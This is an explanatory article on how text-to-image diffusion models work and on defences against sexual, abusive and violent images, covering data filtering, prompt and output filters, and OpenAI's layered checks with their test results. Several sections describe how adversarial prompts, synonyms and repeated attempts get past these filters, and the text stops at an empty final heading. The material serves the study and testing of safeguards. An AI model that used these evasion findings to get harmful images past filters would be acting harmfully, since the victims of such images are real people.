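# Defending text-to-image diffusion models against harmful content, and when the defences reduce misuse

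## How does a text-to-image diffusion model work, and what harm are defences meant to prevent?

A text-to-image diffusion model turns a written description, called a prompt, into a picture. It starts from random noise and removes the noise step by step until an image appears. Researchers in Munich and the companies Runway and Stability AI released the best-known example, Stable Diffusion, in August 2022. It runs on a home computer with a modest graphics card. Most people use such models for illustration, design or amusement, but some use them to make sexual pictures of people they know, images of child abuse, or propaganda. Researchers and companies have built many defences that act at different points in image generation to prevent this misuse.

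### From prompt to picture

Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021) described the design that Stable Diffusion follows in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*. To train the model, developers add a known amount of random noise to a captioned image and have a network, the denoiser, predict that noise from the noisy image and the caption. Training adjusts the network's parameters, or weights, to reduce the squared difference between the predicted and actual noise. After very many repetitions, the denoiser can estimate which part of an image is noise, whatever the noise level. Stable Diffusion's developers took their training examples from LAION-5B, a public collection of about five billion captioned images from the web.

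Given a prompt such as "a photograph of an astronaut riding a horse", the program splits the text into short pieces called tokens and passes them to the text encoder, a network that turns each token into a list of numbers called its embedding. Early versions of Stable Diffusion use the text encoder from CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained to match pictures with captions, so prompts with similar meanings tend to get similar embeddings. The denoiser receives only the embeddings, not the words. This matters for defence because two prompts with almost no words in common can lead the denoiser to produce much the same picture.

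The program also generates a grid of random numbers. The grid is smaller than the final image because, to save computing time, Rombach and colleagues made the whole process work in latent space, a compressed form of the image, instead of on pixels. In Stable Diffusion, each side shrinks eightfold. A picture of 512 by 512 pixels, with three colour values per pixel, takes 786,432 numbers, and its latent version takes 16,384.

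The program then removes the noise gradually, typically over a few dozen steps. At each step, the denoiser receives the noisy grid, the step number and the prompt's embeddings, and predicts the noise; the program then removes some of it. The prompt influences this prediction through cross-attention layers, which compute softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V. Q holds a "query" vector for each region of the grid, K and V hold a "key" and a "value" vector for each token of the prompt, and d is the number of entries in each key vector. The better a region's query matches a token's key, the more that token's value contributes to the region. The patch that is becoming the horse therefore draws heavily on the token "horse". Several defences edit the matrices that produce K and V.

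After the last step, another network, the decoder, turns the grid into pixels in a single pass, producing a picture of the astronaut on the horse. Different starting noise would have produced a different astronaut and horse, but the same noise with the same settings always gives the same picture.

### Guidance

A denoiser that works only in this way tends to follow its prompt loosely. An earlier remedy used a separate image classifier to push each step towards the desired content, which meant training the classifier on noisy images as well. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, found a way to do without the classifier, and their method became standard. In the notation of *Implementing and Experimenting with Diffusion Models for Text-to-Image Generation* (2022), slightly simplified, it reads:

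e = e(no prompt) + s [e(prompt) − e(no prompt)]

Each e is a prediction of noise, a grid of numbers the same size as the latent image. The denoiser makes two predictions at every step from the same noisy grid. It receives the embeddings of the astronaut prompt for e(prompt) and an empty caption for e(no prompt). The difference in the square brackets is how the prompt changes the prediction. The guidance scale, s, sets how strongly the program amplifies that change. The e on the left is the combined prediction the program uses at that step.

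With s = 0, the prompt has no effect. With s = 1, the two e(no prompt) terms cancel, leaving only the prediction for the prompt. Values above 1 overshoot that prediction by design. For example, if the denoiser predicts 0.2 for one number in the grid without the prompt and 0.3 with it, s = 7 gives 0.2 + 7 × 0.1 = 0.9, far above both predictions.

Ho and Salimans write the same rule as (1 + w)e(prompt) − w·e(no prompt), which is the formula above with s = 1 + w. They train a single network to make both predictions by blanking out the caption at random during training. The developers of Stable Diffusion did this for 10% of the examples in the final rounds of training. As s rises, the pictures fit the prompt better but resemble one another more.

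Guidance amplifies the effect of harmful and harmless prompts alike. Anyone who controls the generation process can also use guidance as a defence, by changing s, replacing one of the two predictions, or adding a term that pushes the image away from unwanted content.

### Five places to intervene, and who controls them

A defence can act on the training data, the prompt, the text encoder, the denoising process or the finished image. How much it achieves depends heavily on who runs the model. Users can reach a hosted model only through its provider's service, and the provider controls all five of these. Anyone can download, run and change the parameters of an open-weight model, so its developer loses most of its control once the model is published.

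| Place | What a defence does there | What someone who has downloaded the model can do |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Removes harmful images before training | Train the finished model further on other images |
| Prompt | Blocks a forbidden request (prompt filter) | Run the model without the filter |
| Text encoder | Retrains the encoder so that harmful prompts lose their effect | Use a different encoder |
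| Denoising | Changes the process while it runs (inference-time steering) or edits the denoiser's weights (concept erasure) | Leave out the steering, or retrain the edited denoiser |
| Finished image | Blocks a harmful picture before the user sees it (output filter) | Run the model without the filter |

Despite the right-hand column, some defences on an open-weight model are still worth having. Skipping a filter takes no skill, but retraining a model that was trained without any sexual images takes data, computing power and some knowledge. How much work that is in practice, and for whom, is one of the main disputes about these techniques.

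OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) describes safeguards a hosted provider can use. The chat model can refuse a request before image generation starts. Classifiers then check the prompt and any uploaded picture. Further classifiers and a model trained to reason about the company's content rules check the result. The company compares uploads with known abuse material. It rejects confirmed matches, reports them to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), the US clearing house for such reports, and bans the account, which is impossible when someone runs a model offline on their own machine.

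Offenders appear to understand this. Analysts at the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds child sexual abuse material online and works to have it removed, call open-source models offenders' "tool of choice" in *Harm without limits* (2026). They have seen offenders on dark web forums warn one another against cloud services for fear of being traced, and some forums ban members who try to use them. This evidence comes from communities that care a great deal about anonymity, so it may not apply to a teenager with a phone. But it means the people most determined to make the worst material have largely moved to the models whose defences are easiest to remove.

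Hosted services have partly moved away from diffusion. OpenAI stated in March 2025 that its older DALL·E generator was a diffusion model and that the image generator in GPT-4o was autoregressive, meaning that it predicts each piece of an image from the pieces before it. Methods that edit a diffusion denoiser or steer its steps have no obvious counterpart in an autoregressive model, so their success in diffusion research is weak evidence about such a system. Filters on prompts and finished images carry over more easily because they don't depend on how the generator works internally. Stable Diffusion's architecture has also changed. The XL version has two text encoders where the original had one, and version 3 replaced the original U-Net denoiser with a transformer.

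### The harms

Non-consensual sexual images show a real person naked or in a sexual act that never took place. In South Korea in 2024, according to the Internet Watch Foundation, coordinated networks on the messaging service Telegram circulated thousands of such fakes, with victims in more than 200 schools and universities and in the military. More than 80% of the people police arrested were teenagers. At the turn of 2026, the scandal over Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, showed that a mainstream hosted service could also produce such pictures. Many of these fakes begin with a photograph of the victim, which a diffusion model can alter by adding noise and then denoising it under a new prompt. A defence tested only on text prompts may therefore miss a common form of the abuse.

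Child sexual abuse material is the most serious category and has the clearest legal position, although laws differ. British law bans it however it was made and whether or not it looks real. US federal law covers generated images under the statutes on abuse material if they depict a real child and under obscenity law if they do not, though one district court has held that the Constitution may protect purely private possession. The Internet Watch Foundation disputes the argument that wholly synthetic images have no victim and might even serve offenders as a substitute. It says that no evidence supports substitution, and that offenders train models on photographs of real abuse, including pictures of survivors who are now adults. Survivors whose faces appear in new abuse images are victims of those images, regardless of how viewing them affects the viewer.

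Gore, hateful imagery and deception are harder to define, because the same picture can be acceptable in one setting and harmful in another. OpenAI generally permits violence in artistic and fictional contexts but tries to block photorealistic graphic violence in some other contexts. It allows hateful symbols in critical or educational contexts but tries to stop extremist propaganda. Image generators can also be used to deceive, by producing what looks like a photograph of an event that never happened or of a politician doing something discreditable. The DALL·E models had technical measures intended to block all images of public figures. For GPT-4o, OpenAI allowed images of adult public figures, subject to its other rules, partly to permit satire and political speech, and it let those figures opt out.

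Researchers often use nudity as a proxy for sexual harm because a classifier can detect it. But a classifier can't determine from an image whether the person shown consented. It can give the same score to a nude of an invented adult and a nude of somebody's colleague, although only the colleague has been wronged. A model that can't generate nudity will produce fewer fake nudes of real people, but it will also be less useful to artists, and it may still generate clothed images that degrade a real person.

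The best figures on scale are for child sexual abuse material, because specialist bodies count cases. In the first half of 2026, the Internet Watch Foundation assessed 6,310 AI-generated images that met the legal definition (bdnews24.com, 2026, *AI-generated child sexual abuse images in first half of 2026*), 40% more than the roughly 4,500 in all of 2025. The foundation's larger total for 2025, 8,029, includes 3,443 videos. These figures cover only what analysts find, and the foundation's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* notes that the video count depends partly on where they look. The figures also depend on analysts recognising an image as AI-generated, which they do if it contains obvious mistakes, if the victim says so, or if its maker left information about the method (Euronews, 2026). As generators improve, the mistakes disappear, so the count probably misses a growing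 share of AI-generated images.

American figures are far larger but measure something different. NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* lists more than 400,000 reports linked to generative AI in 2025, up from 67,000 in 2024. An earlier NCMEC total was 1.5 million, but 1.1 million of those reports came from Amazon's AI services and contained nothing investigators could act on. About half of the 400,000 reports do not make clear what part AI played. About 145,000 concern people who used AI on an existing abuse file without a text prompt, over 30,000 concern attempts to combine an uploaded file with a prompt, and about 7,000 concern users who generated or possessed AI-made material. The total therefore does not measure how often a text-to-image model turned a prompt into an abuse image, but it is good evidence that companies and police now encounter the problem in large numbers, and that much of it involves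 existing pictures.

### Misuse and accident

All of these figures concern misuse, in which people use a generator to make content that harms others or breaks the law. A generator can also produce a harmful image that nobody asked for. A prompt leaves most of a picture unspecified, and the model fills in the rest with what is likely given its training images. In a mild example, OpenAI gave DALL·E 3 prompts such as "a happy person" or "a doctor", with no mention of gender, and found men in 86% of the results. Nudity and violence can appear for the same reason. If the training data pair an ordinary word mostly with sexual pictures, an ordinary prompt containing that word can produce one. I2P, a widely used set of test prompts, consists largely of real users' requests that tend to produce sexual or violent images, often without explicit wording.

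A defence has to withstand more from people who want harmful images than from people who get them by accident. A customer who wanted a portrait and got a nude will leave the filter on and welcome any method that makes this happen less often. Someone who wants a nude of a classmate will rephrase the request, try another service, or download a model with no filter. Erasing a concept from an open-weight model may therefore work well for the customer for years, even if it delays the person seeking the nude by only an afternoon.

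## Can harmful images be prevented by filtering the training data?

Developers can limit what a model can draw by filtering harmful images out of its training data. Someone who downloads the model can't undo this filtering by changing a setting. But filters miss some harmful images and discard many harmless ones, and a model can sometimes combine elements of the remaining images to produce the content the developer wanted to exclude.

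### How filtering works

The developer trains a classifier on pictures that people have labelled. The classifier then scores every picture in the collection for how likely it is to be, say, sexual. The developer chooses a threshold, deletes each picture that scores above it along with its caption, and trains the generator on the rest.

How well this works depends on the classifier's recall, the share of harmful images it catches, and its precision, the share of flagged images that really are harmful. Lowering the threshold raises recall but usually reduces precision. Suppose that a collection of 100 million pictures contains 1 million sexual ones, and that the classifier performs as follows at two thresholds:

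| Threshold | Recall | Precision | Sexual images removed | Sexual images left | Harmless images removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 90% | 75% | 900,000 | 100,000 | 300,000 |
| Low | 99% | 20% | 990,000 | 10,000 | 3,960,000 |

At the low threshold, the classifier flags 4.95 million images, of which 990,000 (a fifth) are sexual and 3.96 million are harmless. Ten thousand sexual images remain in the data, a tenth as many as at the higher threshold, but the developer throws away thirteen times as many harmless ones.

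### DALL·E 2 and Stable Diffusion 2

In 2022, OpenAI set a low threshold for removing images from DALL·E 2's training data. It built classifiers for graphic violence and sexual content from a few hundred examples of each, then improved them by labelling images they had flagged and images that resembled ones they had missed. The filters removed about 5% of hundreds of millions of images, and most of the removed images broke no rule. OpenAI accepted this because adding knowledge to a model later is much easier than removing it.

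To check the effect of filtering, OpenAI trained two copies of an earlier generator, GLIDE, one on filtered data and one on unfiltered data. The filtered copy generally produced less explicit and graphic content on request. It also produced almost only men for the prompt "a ceo", while the unfiltered copy produced more men than women. The filters had cut the frequency of the word "woman" in the captions by 14% and of "man" by 6%. OpenAI suspected this difference arose because the web shows women in sexualised contexts more often than men, and because the classifiers themselves might be biased.

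OpenAI compensated by giving some of the remaining pictures more weight in training. A second classifier estimated the probability that a picture came from the unfiltered collection, and OpenAI weighted the picture by P(unfiltered | image) / P(filtered | image). If the first probability is 0.8, the second is 0.2 and the picture counts four times. With these weights, both words returned to within about 1% of their original frequency. OpenAI later relaxed its broad filters for DALL·E 3 and added narrower ones for material such as graphic sexualisation, partly to reduce the bias against images of women. According to the *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023), an early version could still generate racy images, so OpenAI also relied on other defences. OpenAI still screens its training data with safety classifiers, according to its *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026).

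Stability AI made a similar correction in public. For Stable Diffusion 2.0, released in November 2022, it filtered the training data with a classifier that scores pictures from 0 to 1, built by LAION, the German non-profit behind LAION-5B. Hugging Face's *Stable Diffusion v2-1-base Model Card* gives the threshold as 0.1, so the filter discarded even slightly suspect pictures. This "dramatically cut down on the number of people in the dataset", according to Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022), and users had to work harder to get good pictures of people. Within weeks the company raised the threshold to 0.98 and trained the model further on the larger collection. It reported better anatomy and hands in the resulting version 2.1.

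Version 2 also had a new text encoder, so the filter doesn't explain every difference from version 1. Fortune (2022) reported that Emad Mostaque, Stability AI's founder, attributed the loss of sexual content to the cleaned data, and the weaker response to artists' names to the way the model encoded text.

### Abuse material in LAION-5B

LAION had filtered LAION-5B before publishing it. In December 2023, Thiel (2023) reported in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* that the collection contained many hundreds of instances of known child sexual abuse material. Thiel, a researcher at the Stanford Internet Observatory, had mainly checked image hashes against lists held by child-protection organisations. A hash is a digital fingerprint that identifies a picture without anyone having to look at it. LAION then withdrew the collection.

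Withdrawing LAION-5B could not recall the copies, and the dataset is also hard to clean. It consists of links to pictures elsewhere on the web (LAION, 2023), so no central body holds the images. PBS reported that Thiel also wanted legitimate websites to stop offering older versions of Stable Diffusion for download, particularly those that lacked safeguards and that people often used to make abusive images.

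The cleaned collection, Re-LAION-5B, came out in August 2024. LAION (2024) checked its links against 16.2 million hashes, mostly from the Canadian Centre for Child Protection and the Internet Watch Foundation, and removed 2,236 of them. That number is an upper bound on the links that still led to such material, because many were probably dead by then. LAION also used its classifier to make two editions. One leaves out about 65 million entries that scored above 0.95 and had suspicious captions. The other leaves out 176 million, about 3% of the original, to remove most sexual content of any kind.

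LAION concluded that current filters alone cannot guarantee that a web-scale collection is free of abuse material, and urged other developers to use hash lists. Hashes are precise, but they only find pictures that some organisation has already catalogued. Removing those pictures may not stop a model trained on the first edition from generating abuse material, because the training data still includes both children and adult sexual content.

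### Joining concepts learned separately

A diffusion model can draw an astronaut on a horse, even though few photographs show one, because its training data includes many pictures of astronauts and of horses. In the same way, a model trained on both sexual content and images of children might draw abuse even if its training data included no pictures of it. Mostaque gave this as a reason for the filter in Stable Diffusion 2. According to The Decoder, he said that none of his critics had given an intelligible reason for publishing a model that contained both kinds of material.

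Sethi, Zeng and colleagues studied this ability with coloured shapes in *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?* (2026). They trained small models on some pairings of shape and colour and asked them to generate the others. When each shape had appeared in two colours on average, the models got about 40% of the unseen pairings right. With six or more colours, they got every unseen pairing right. At a fixed number of training images, accuracy improved with a greater variety of pairings but not with more examples of the same ones.

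The same models did much worse when asked for values outside the range in their training data. One group, trained on circles with radii from 5 to 20 pixels, could draw circles with a radius of 24 pixels but failed at 27. Some pairings also stayed hard. Models asked for a given number of a given shape mostly failed, even after training on three quarters of the combinations. Photographs are far more varied than coloured shapes, so these numbers don't carry over directly. But the results suggest that deleting one combination from the training data does little to stop a model producing it if both parts appear in many other pictures, and that deleting one part entirely should do much more.

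Filtering to prevent child abuse imagery means removing either images of children or sexual content from the training data. OpenAI once went further and trained a version of GLIDE without any pictures of people. Its researchers could not get that model to draw people, but few customers would want such a model. Two non-profits, Thorn and All Tech Is Human, recommend removing images of children from any dataset that includes adult sexual content. OpenAI, Meta and Google are among the companies that have pledged to follow their guidance.

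### Tests of concept filtering

*Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (Creţu, Kireev and colleagues, 2025) was the first study to test whether removing images of children from the training data would work. It compared more than 20 methods of detecting these images. The best method combined a model that answers questions about images with a long list of words to look for in captions. It caught 93.9% of the images of children in a labelled sample, but wrongly flagged 35% of the images without children. Processing one image at a time, the best methods would take between 10 and 476 years to label two billion images.

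Experiments with real abuse imagery would be illegal and unethical, so Creţu and colleagues used children wearing glasses as a harmless stand-in, with glasses taking the place of sexual content. They trained Stable Diffusion models from scratch on two public collections, of 2.3 million and 34.3 million images, with and without filtering out pictures of children. Filtering removed about 27% of each collection but left an estimated 9,800 pictures of children in the smaller one and 519,000 in the larger. Human raters then judged the models' output.

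The researchers measured difficulty as the smallest number of attempts, n, that gives someone at least a 95% chance of one or more successes. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability r, that chance is 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ. With ordinary prompts, n was 12 for the filtered model trained on the smaller collection and 9 for the one trained on the larger. An automated search for better prompts lowered these figures to 9 and 7. Needing 12 attempts, which corresponds to a success rate of a little over 22% per image, would hardly stop a determined person.

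Filtering did make the children look older, about 15 on average compared with 7 or 8 without it. A 15-year-old is still legally a child, so this does not solve the problem.

Creţu and colleagues concluded that filtering gives limited protection to hosted models and none to open-weight models, whose users can train them further to restore the missing concept. The conclusion about hosted models applies only to filtering used alone. If a provider also checks prompts and finished images, it has more chances to catch someone who needs twelve attempts than someone who needs one or two, although a user with several accounts can spread the attempts out. Using glasses as a stand-in for sexual abuse is another weakness of the study, because abuse is a more complex subject and nobody can lawfully check how closely the two match.

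The thousands of pictures the detector missed probably explain much of the failure. *How Many Images Does It Take?* (2024) estimates that a model needs between 200 and 600 pictures to imitate a particular face or artistic style. A detector that catches 94% would cut 1,000 pictures of one celebrity to 60, well below that range, but it would leave too many pictures of something as common as children. To test what a perfect filter would achieve, Creţu and colleagues also asked Stable Diffusion 1.4 for a cartoon creature that first appeared after the model was trained. None of their prompts produced the creature.

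Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026), in *No Safe Dose*, studied a broader range of harm, including violence, nudity, weapons and self-harm. They trained the same generator on datasets with different shares of unsafe images, then generated 10,000 images with each resulting model, using 9,000 prompts meant to elicit unsafe content and 1,000 harmless ones.

| Unsafe images in the training data | Unsafe images among the results |
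|---|---|
| 0% | 16.6% |
| 1.2% | 20.6% |
| 5% | 25.5% |
| 9.6% | 26.4% |

Cutting the share of unsafe images in the training data from 1.2% to zero helped almost as much as cutting it from 5% to 1.2%, so a filter that misses a small share loses much of the benefit. Filtering reduced sexual content and nudity the most, while hate and self-harm showed no clear relation to the training data. A hateful image often depends on context, and a model can compose one from ordinary things. On harmless prompts, about 1% of each model's images were unsafe however clean its training data was, so filtering helped only on prompts that sought unsafe content.

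The 16.6% that remained after filtering is harder to interpret. When Friedrich and colleagues rebuilt the collection using only images that four separate classifiers all labelled safe, the figure fell only to 13.6%. They attribute the remainder mainly to the generator's ability to compose unsafe pictures from safe ones, which they inferred by ruling out other causes rather than observed directly. The figure also depends on which classifier is used, ranging from 9.2% to 19.3% across the four for the fully filtered model.

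### What filtering costs and how long it lasts

Friedrich and colleagues found no measurable loss of image quality from filtering, which seems to contradict Stability AI's experience with images of people. The difference may be due to how much was removed. Friedrich's filter took out 1.2% of the images, while Stability AI set its threshold to remove even slightly suspect pictures. Average quality scores can also miss damage to particular subjects. In Creţu and colleagues' experiments, a standard quality measure barely changed in most comparisons, yet one of the two filtered models was worse at drawing playgrounds, and both drew older women when asked for a "mother". A more precise filter fixed some of these problems and introduced others.

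Some users objected to losing uses of the models. A moderator of the Unstable Diffusion forum complained to The Decoder about the limits that Stability AI and its competitors impose, saying, "An artist's brush is not blocked from drawing anything." Artists who draw nudes have a fair grievance, because the filter removes the model's ability to generate them, whatever the user's purpose.

Retraining also takes a lot of computing time. The first Stable Diffusion took 200,000 hours of processor time on high-end graphics chips to train, according to Hugging Face's model card. A developer who discovers after release that the filter missed a category must repeat much of that training or use a less computationally demanding method that edits the finished model.

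Filtering the training data gives the developer of an open-weight model a defence that users can't simply switch off, as they can an output filter. Users can still add the missing knowledge, but this takes further training, though far less than building a model from scratch, as Stability AI's quick repair of Stable Diffusion 2.0 showed. Mostaque reminded critics that they could train the model on sexual content if they wanted it.

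Further training can also weaken the defence unintentionally. Friedrich and colleagues trained their cleanest model a little more on a small set of attractive pictures, all of which their four classifiers had rated safe. The model's share of unsafe results rose from 16.6% to 25.3%, perhaps because it got better at drawing realistic pictures of every kind.

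## How do filters on prompts and finished images work?

Prompt filters check requests, and output filters check finished images. Both work alongside the model without changing it, so a provider that finds a gap in a filter can update it without retraining the model.

### Word lists

The simplest prompt filter is a list of forbidden words. Midjourney, a hosted image generator, uses one, as Liu, Khakzar and colleagues (2024) note in *Latent Guard*. Checking a list takes almost no time, but the filter ignores meaning. It blocks "a glass of wine" if it searches for "ass" anywhere in the text, and it allows "a man gets killed" if the list contains "murder" but not "killed".

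To measure how much this matters, Liu and colleagues had a language model write prompts about 723 harmful concepts and then rewrite each prompt without the harmful part, so that "a man gets murdered" became "a man gets kissed". In other versions of the harmful prompts, they replaced the telltale word with a synonym or with text optimised to give the same embedding. The table shows the share of prompts that each of three filters classified correctly, for concepts left out of Latent Guard's training. About half the prompts were harmless, so guessing would score about 50%.

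| Filter | Harmful word present | Synonym | Adversarial text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word list | 89.5% | 48.2% | 49.4% |
| General language model | 74.6% | 75.7% | 86.2% |
| Latent Guard | 86.7% | 82.4% | 81.9% |

The word list did best when the listed word was there. When it wasn't, the list let nearly everything through.

### Comparing meanings

Latent Guard, the filter that Liu and colleagues built, keeps the list but compares embeddings instead of letters. It adds a small network to the generator's own text encoder. For each concept on the list, this network uses cross-attention, with the concept as the query and the prompt's tokens as the keys and values. If the concept is "murder", the token "murdered" gets a lot of weight and the tokens "a" and "man" get little. The network then produces one vector for the concept, h(c), and one for the prompt as weighted by that concept, h(p, c). The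 filter lets the prompt through only if

D(h(c), h(p, c)) ≥ γ for every concept c on the list

D is the cosine distance, which is small when two vectors point in nearly the same direction, and γ is a threshold that the provider sets. A higher γ blocks more prompts.

Training moves each concept's vector closer to the prompts that contain the concept and further from the harmless rewrites. When Liu and colleagues left out the harmless rewrites, Latent Guard's AUROC on synonyms fell from 91% to 61%. AUROC is the probability that a filter gives a randomly chosen harmful prompt a higher risk score than a randomly chosen harmless one. It doesn't depend on the threshold, and guessing gives 50%.

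A provider can add a concept to Latent Guard's list, such as the name of a newly elected president, without retraining the filter. But the filter's accuracy depends on how much the list covers. On a separate collection of prompts, accuracy fell from 79% to 55% with only a tenth of the listed concepts. Latent Guard's main advantage over the language model was speed. It took about 1 millisecond per prompt, while the language model took 383. The language model did better on adversarial text, even though it was small by current standards, with 7 billion parameters.

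*GuardT2I* (Yang, Gao and colleagues, 2024) turns a prompt's embedding back into words, because an adversarial prompt can look like nonsense to a person while its embedding carries the same meaning as an explicit request. The researchers trained a language model to reconstruct captions from their embeddings, using an unfiltered collection that included sexual and violent captions. GuardT2I searches the reconstructed prompt for forbidden words and measures how closely it matches the original. An ordinary prompt comes back almost unchanged, while an adversarial one comes back quite different, often with explicit words that the user never typed.

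Moderators can also read the reconstruction to see why a prompt was blocked. Across six collections of harmful prompts, GuardT2I averaged an AUROC of 96.8%, compared with 91.5% for OpenAI's moderation service, 87.5% for Amazon's and 77.2% for Microsoft's.

### Checking a half-finished image

The denoiser's prediction of the noise at each step depends on the prompt, so it holds information about the picture long before the picture is recognisable. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing It Before It Happens*, trained a small classifier on these predictions, using 1,400 prompts from the I2P collection and 1,400 captions of everyday photographs. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, the classifier examines the prediction at the fifth of 50 steps, and generation stops if the classifier flags it.

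The researchers compared this detector with seven text filters on two test sets. The plain set had 647 other I2P prompts, covering sexual content, violence, self-harm, harassment, hate, shocking content and illegal activity. For the adversarial set, they used five automated attack methods to rework 200 more I2P prompts about sexual content. They paired each set with an equal number of harmless photo captions. The last column below shows how many harmless captions each filter would block with its threshold set to catch 95% of the adversarial prompts.

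| Filter | Accuracy, plain prompts | Accuracy, adversarial prompts | AUROC, adversarial prompts | Harmless captions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSFW-text-classifier | 58.8% | 71.1% | 62.8% | 90.5% |
| Detoxify | 50.5% | 56.4% | 71.6% | 90.4% |
| OpenAI moderation | 57.5% | 66.1% | 93.2% | 34.7% |
| Aliyun moderation | 52.8% | 56.9% | 56.9% | 100% |
| Azure (Microsoft) | 57.0% | 72.8% | 74.5% | 97.6% |
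| Latent Guard | 57.3% | 61.3% | 70.5% | 79.2% |
| GuardT2I | 51.7% | 65.2% | 96.9% | 15.1% |
| In-generation detector | 91.0% | 93.9% | 98.1% | 7.4% |

The text filters classified between 56% and 73% of the adversarial set correctly, when guessing would give 50%. They did worse on the plain set, probably because I2P prompts often avoid explicit words. The test also counts every I2P prompt as harmful, even those that would produce a harmless picture.

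Some of the filters are better than their accuracy suggests. GuardT2I was only 65% accurate on the adversarial set, but its AUROC was within about a point of the new detector's, so it ranked harmful prompts above harmless ones almost as well. Its threshold was too high for these prompts. A provider could lower it, but GuardT2I would then block about 15% of harmless requests, compared with 7% for the new detector. Changing the threshold would not help most of the other filters much.

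The new detector also had an advantage because its training examples came from the same two collections as the test prompts. Photo captions read differently from the requests people type into image generators, so the detector may have partly learned to tell the two styles apart.

GuardT2I's accuracy also varied with the attack, from 52% against one to nearly 100% against another. Because of this variation, *AEIOU* (2024), which presents a different prompt filter, warns that resistance to one family of attacks doesn't imply resistance to another.

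### Checking the finished image

An output filter classifies the finished image, so a cleverly worded prompt is not enough to get past it. But the provider has to generate the whole image before blocking it, which wastes computation.

Stable Diffusion came with such a filter, the Safety Checker. Its weights date from 20 August 2022, according to the file history of *stable-diffusion-v1-4* (2022), the public repository of CompVis, the Munich research group that helped build the model. The checker uses CLIP to turn the finished picture into an embedding and compares it with a fixed list of forbidden concepts. The developers set a separate threshold for each concept by hand. They kept the list secret to make the filter harder to reverse-engineer, according to *Stable Diffusion v1-4*, DeepInfra's copy of the model card, but other researchers still reverse-engineered it.

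The checker also blocked many harmless pictures. Schramowski, Brack and colleagues (2023) therefore used other classifiers for their experiments in *Safe Latent Diffusion*, although they thought the checker was good enough for warning users and hiding pictures that might be inappropriate.

### How OpenAI combines filters

In September 2026, OpenAI described the filters around ChatGPT Images 2.5, which runs on two image models named Sunburst and Flare. A request passes through four stages:

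1. A language model checks the request against OpenAI's rules and can refuse it.
2. A second model, the monitor, checks the text and any uploaded pictures together. This matters for edits, because a holiday photograph and a short instruction may each be harmless on their own.
3. The image model generates the picture.
4. The monitor checks the picture before the user sees it.

OpenAI (2026) has since published a model card for a separate classifier that detects child sexual abuse images.

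To test the whole system, OpenAI wrote prompts designed to produce forbidden pictures and sorted the results into three outcomes. In a "safe generation", the prompt led to a picture that broke no rule. In an "unsafe generation blocked", the filters would have stopped the user from seeing a picture. In an "unsafe generation presented", no filter stopped a forbidden picture. The table gives Sunburst's results for the main categories, along with the "unsafe generation presented" results for the previous version, ChatGPT Images 2.0.

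| Category | Safe image | Blocked | Unsafe image shown | Unsafe image shown by Images 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All prompts | 77.0% | 21.9% | 1.09% | 1.64% |
| Sexual | 10.4% | 89.1% | 0.52% | 2.07% |
| Violence and gore | 83.1% | 16.3% | 0.64% | 1.93% |
| Hate | 87.7% | 11.9% | 0.36% | 0.36% |
| Extremism | 84.6% | 15.4% | 0.00% | 2.56% |
| Self-harm | 76.6% | 22.3% | 1.13% | 1.51% |
| Wrongdoing | 86.9% | 10.2% | 2.86% | 2.45% |

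Most sexual prompts ended in a block, and only a tenth led to a safe picture. Of the sexual prompts that didn't lead to a safe picture, about 1 in 170 produced an unsafe one that the user would have seen, compared with more than 1 in 5 for prompts about wrongdoing. This may be because nudity is usually easy to recognise, whereas a picture that helps somebody commit a crime can look like any other diagram.

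Sunburst seems to have shown fewer unsafe pictures than its predecessor, but the counts were too small for any of the differences to be statistically significant. OpenAI gave both versions the same prompts and used McNemar's test, which looks only at the prompts where the outcomes differed and calculates how likely such an uneven split would be if neither version were better. The percentages for sexual content are consistent with a set of 193 prompts, on which the older version would have shown four unsafe pictures and Sunburst one. Those for extremism are consistent with a set of 39. A system that failed 5% of the time would still have about a one-in-seven chance of no failures on 39 prompts.

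The two significant overall changes were a rise in the share of safe pictures, from 75.2% to 77.0%, and a fall in the share of blocked requests, from 23.1% to 21.9%.

### Why 1.09% is not the rate in ordinary use

OpenAI chose test prompts that were likely to produce unsafe pictures. Most people ask for things like birthday cards and logos, so a far smaller share of ordinary requests should end in an unsafe picture. But people create 4 billion images a week with OpenAI's products, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026). If one request in 10,000 were like the test prompts and the filters performed as they did in the test, about 4,400 unsafe pictures would reach users every week.

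The 1.09% figure understates a determined person's chance of success, because the test used a fixed set of prompts, while a person can learn from each refusal and try again. If every attempt had an independent 1.09% chance, 274 attempts would give a 95% chance of at least one success. Creţu and colleagues found that 12 attempts were enough against a model protected only by filtered training data. The comparison is rough because the two tests measured different kinds of content, but a provider would have many more chances to notice an account that made 274 attempts than one that made 12.

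### What each layer adds

OpenAI's *System Card* for ChatGPT Images 2.0 (April 2026) gives separate results for the prompt and image checks. An automated grader judged that 685 of 3,112 test pictures broke the rules. The image check caught 598 of them and the prompt check 529. Together they caught 658, or 96.1%, so adding the prompt check to the image check cut the number of misses from 87 to 27. That is somewhat more than the 20 or so expected if the two checks' misses were unrelated, so to some extent they miss the same pictures.

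ChatGPT Images 2.0 also has a thinking mode, in which the model reasons about a request before generating a picture and tries to turn a harmful request into a harmless picture. Before filtering, 6.7% of test pictures in this mode broke the rules, compared with 22.0% in the standard mode. But the filters caught only 87.5% of the thinking mode's harmful pictures, perhaps because these were harder to recognise. Unsafe pictures that passed the filters therefore made up nearly the same share of all test pictures in both modes, 0.84% with thinking and 0.87% without.

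These figures are hard to compare between system cards. ChatGPT Images 2.0 showed unsafe pictures for 0.87% of the test prompts in April and 1.64% in September. The rate presumably rose because OpenAI had changed the prompts or the grading. OpenAI released Images 2.6 on 4 November 2026 and lists a new system card for it on its *Deployment safety* page, so the September results describe an earlier version.

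### False positives

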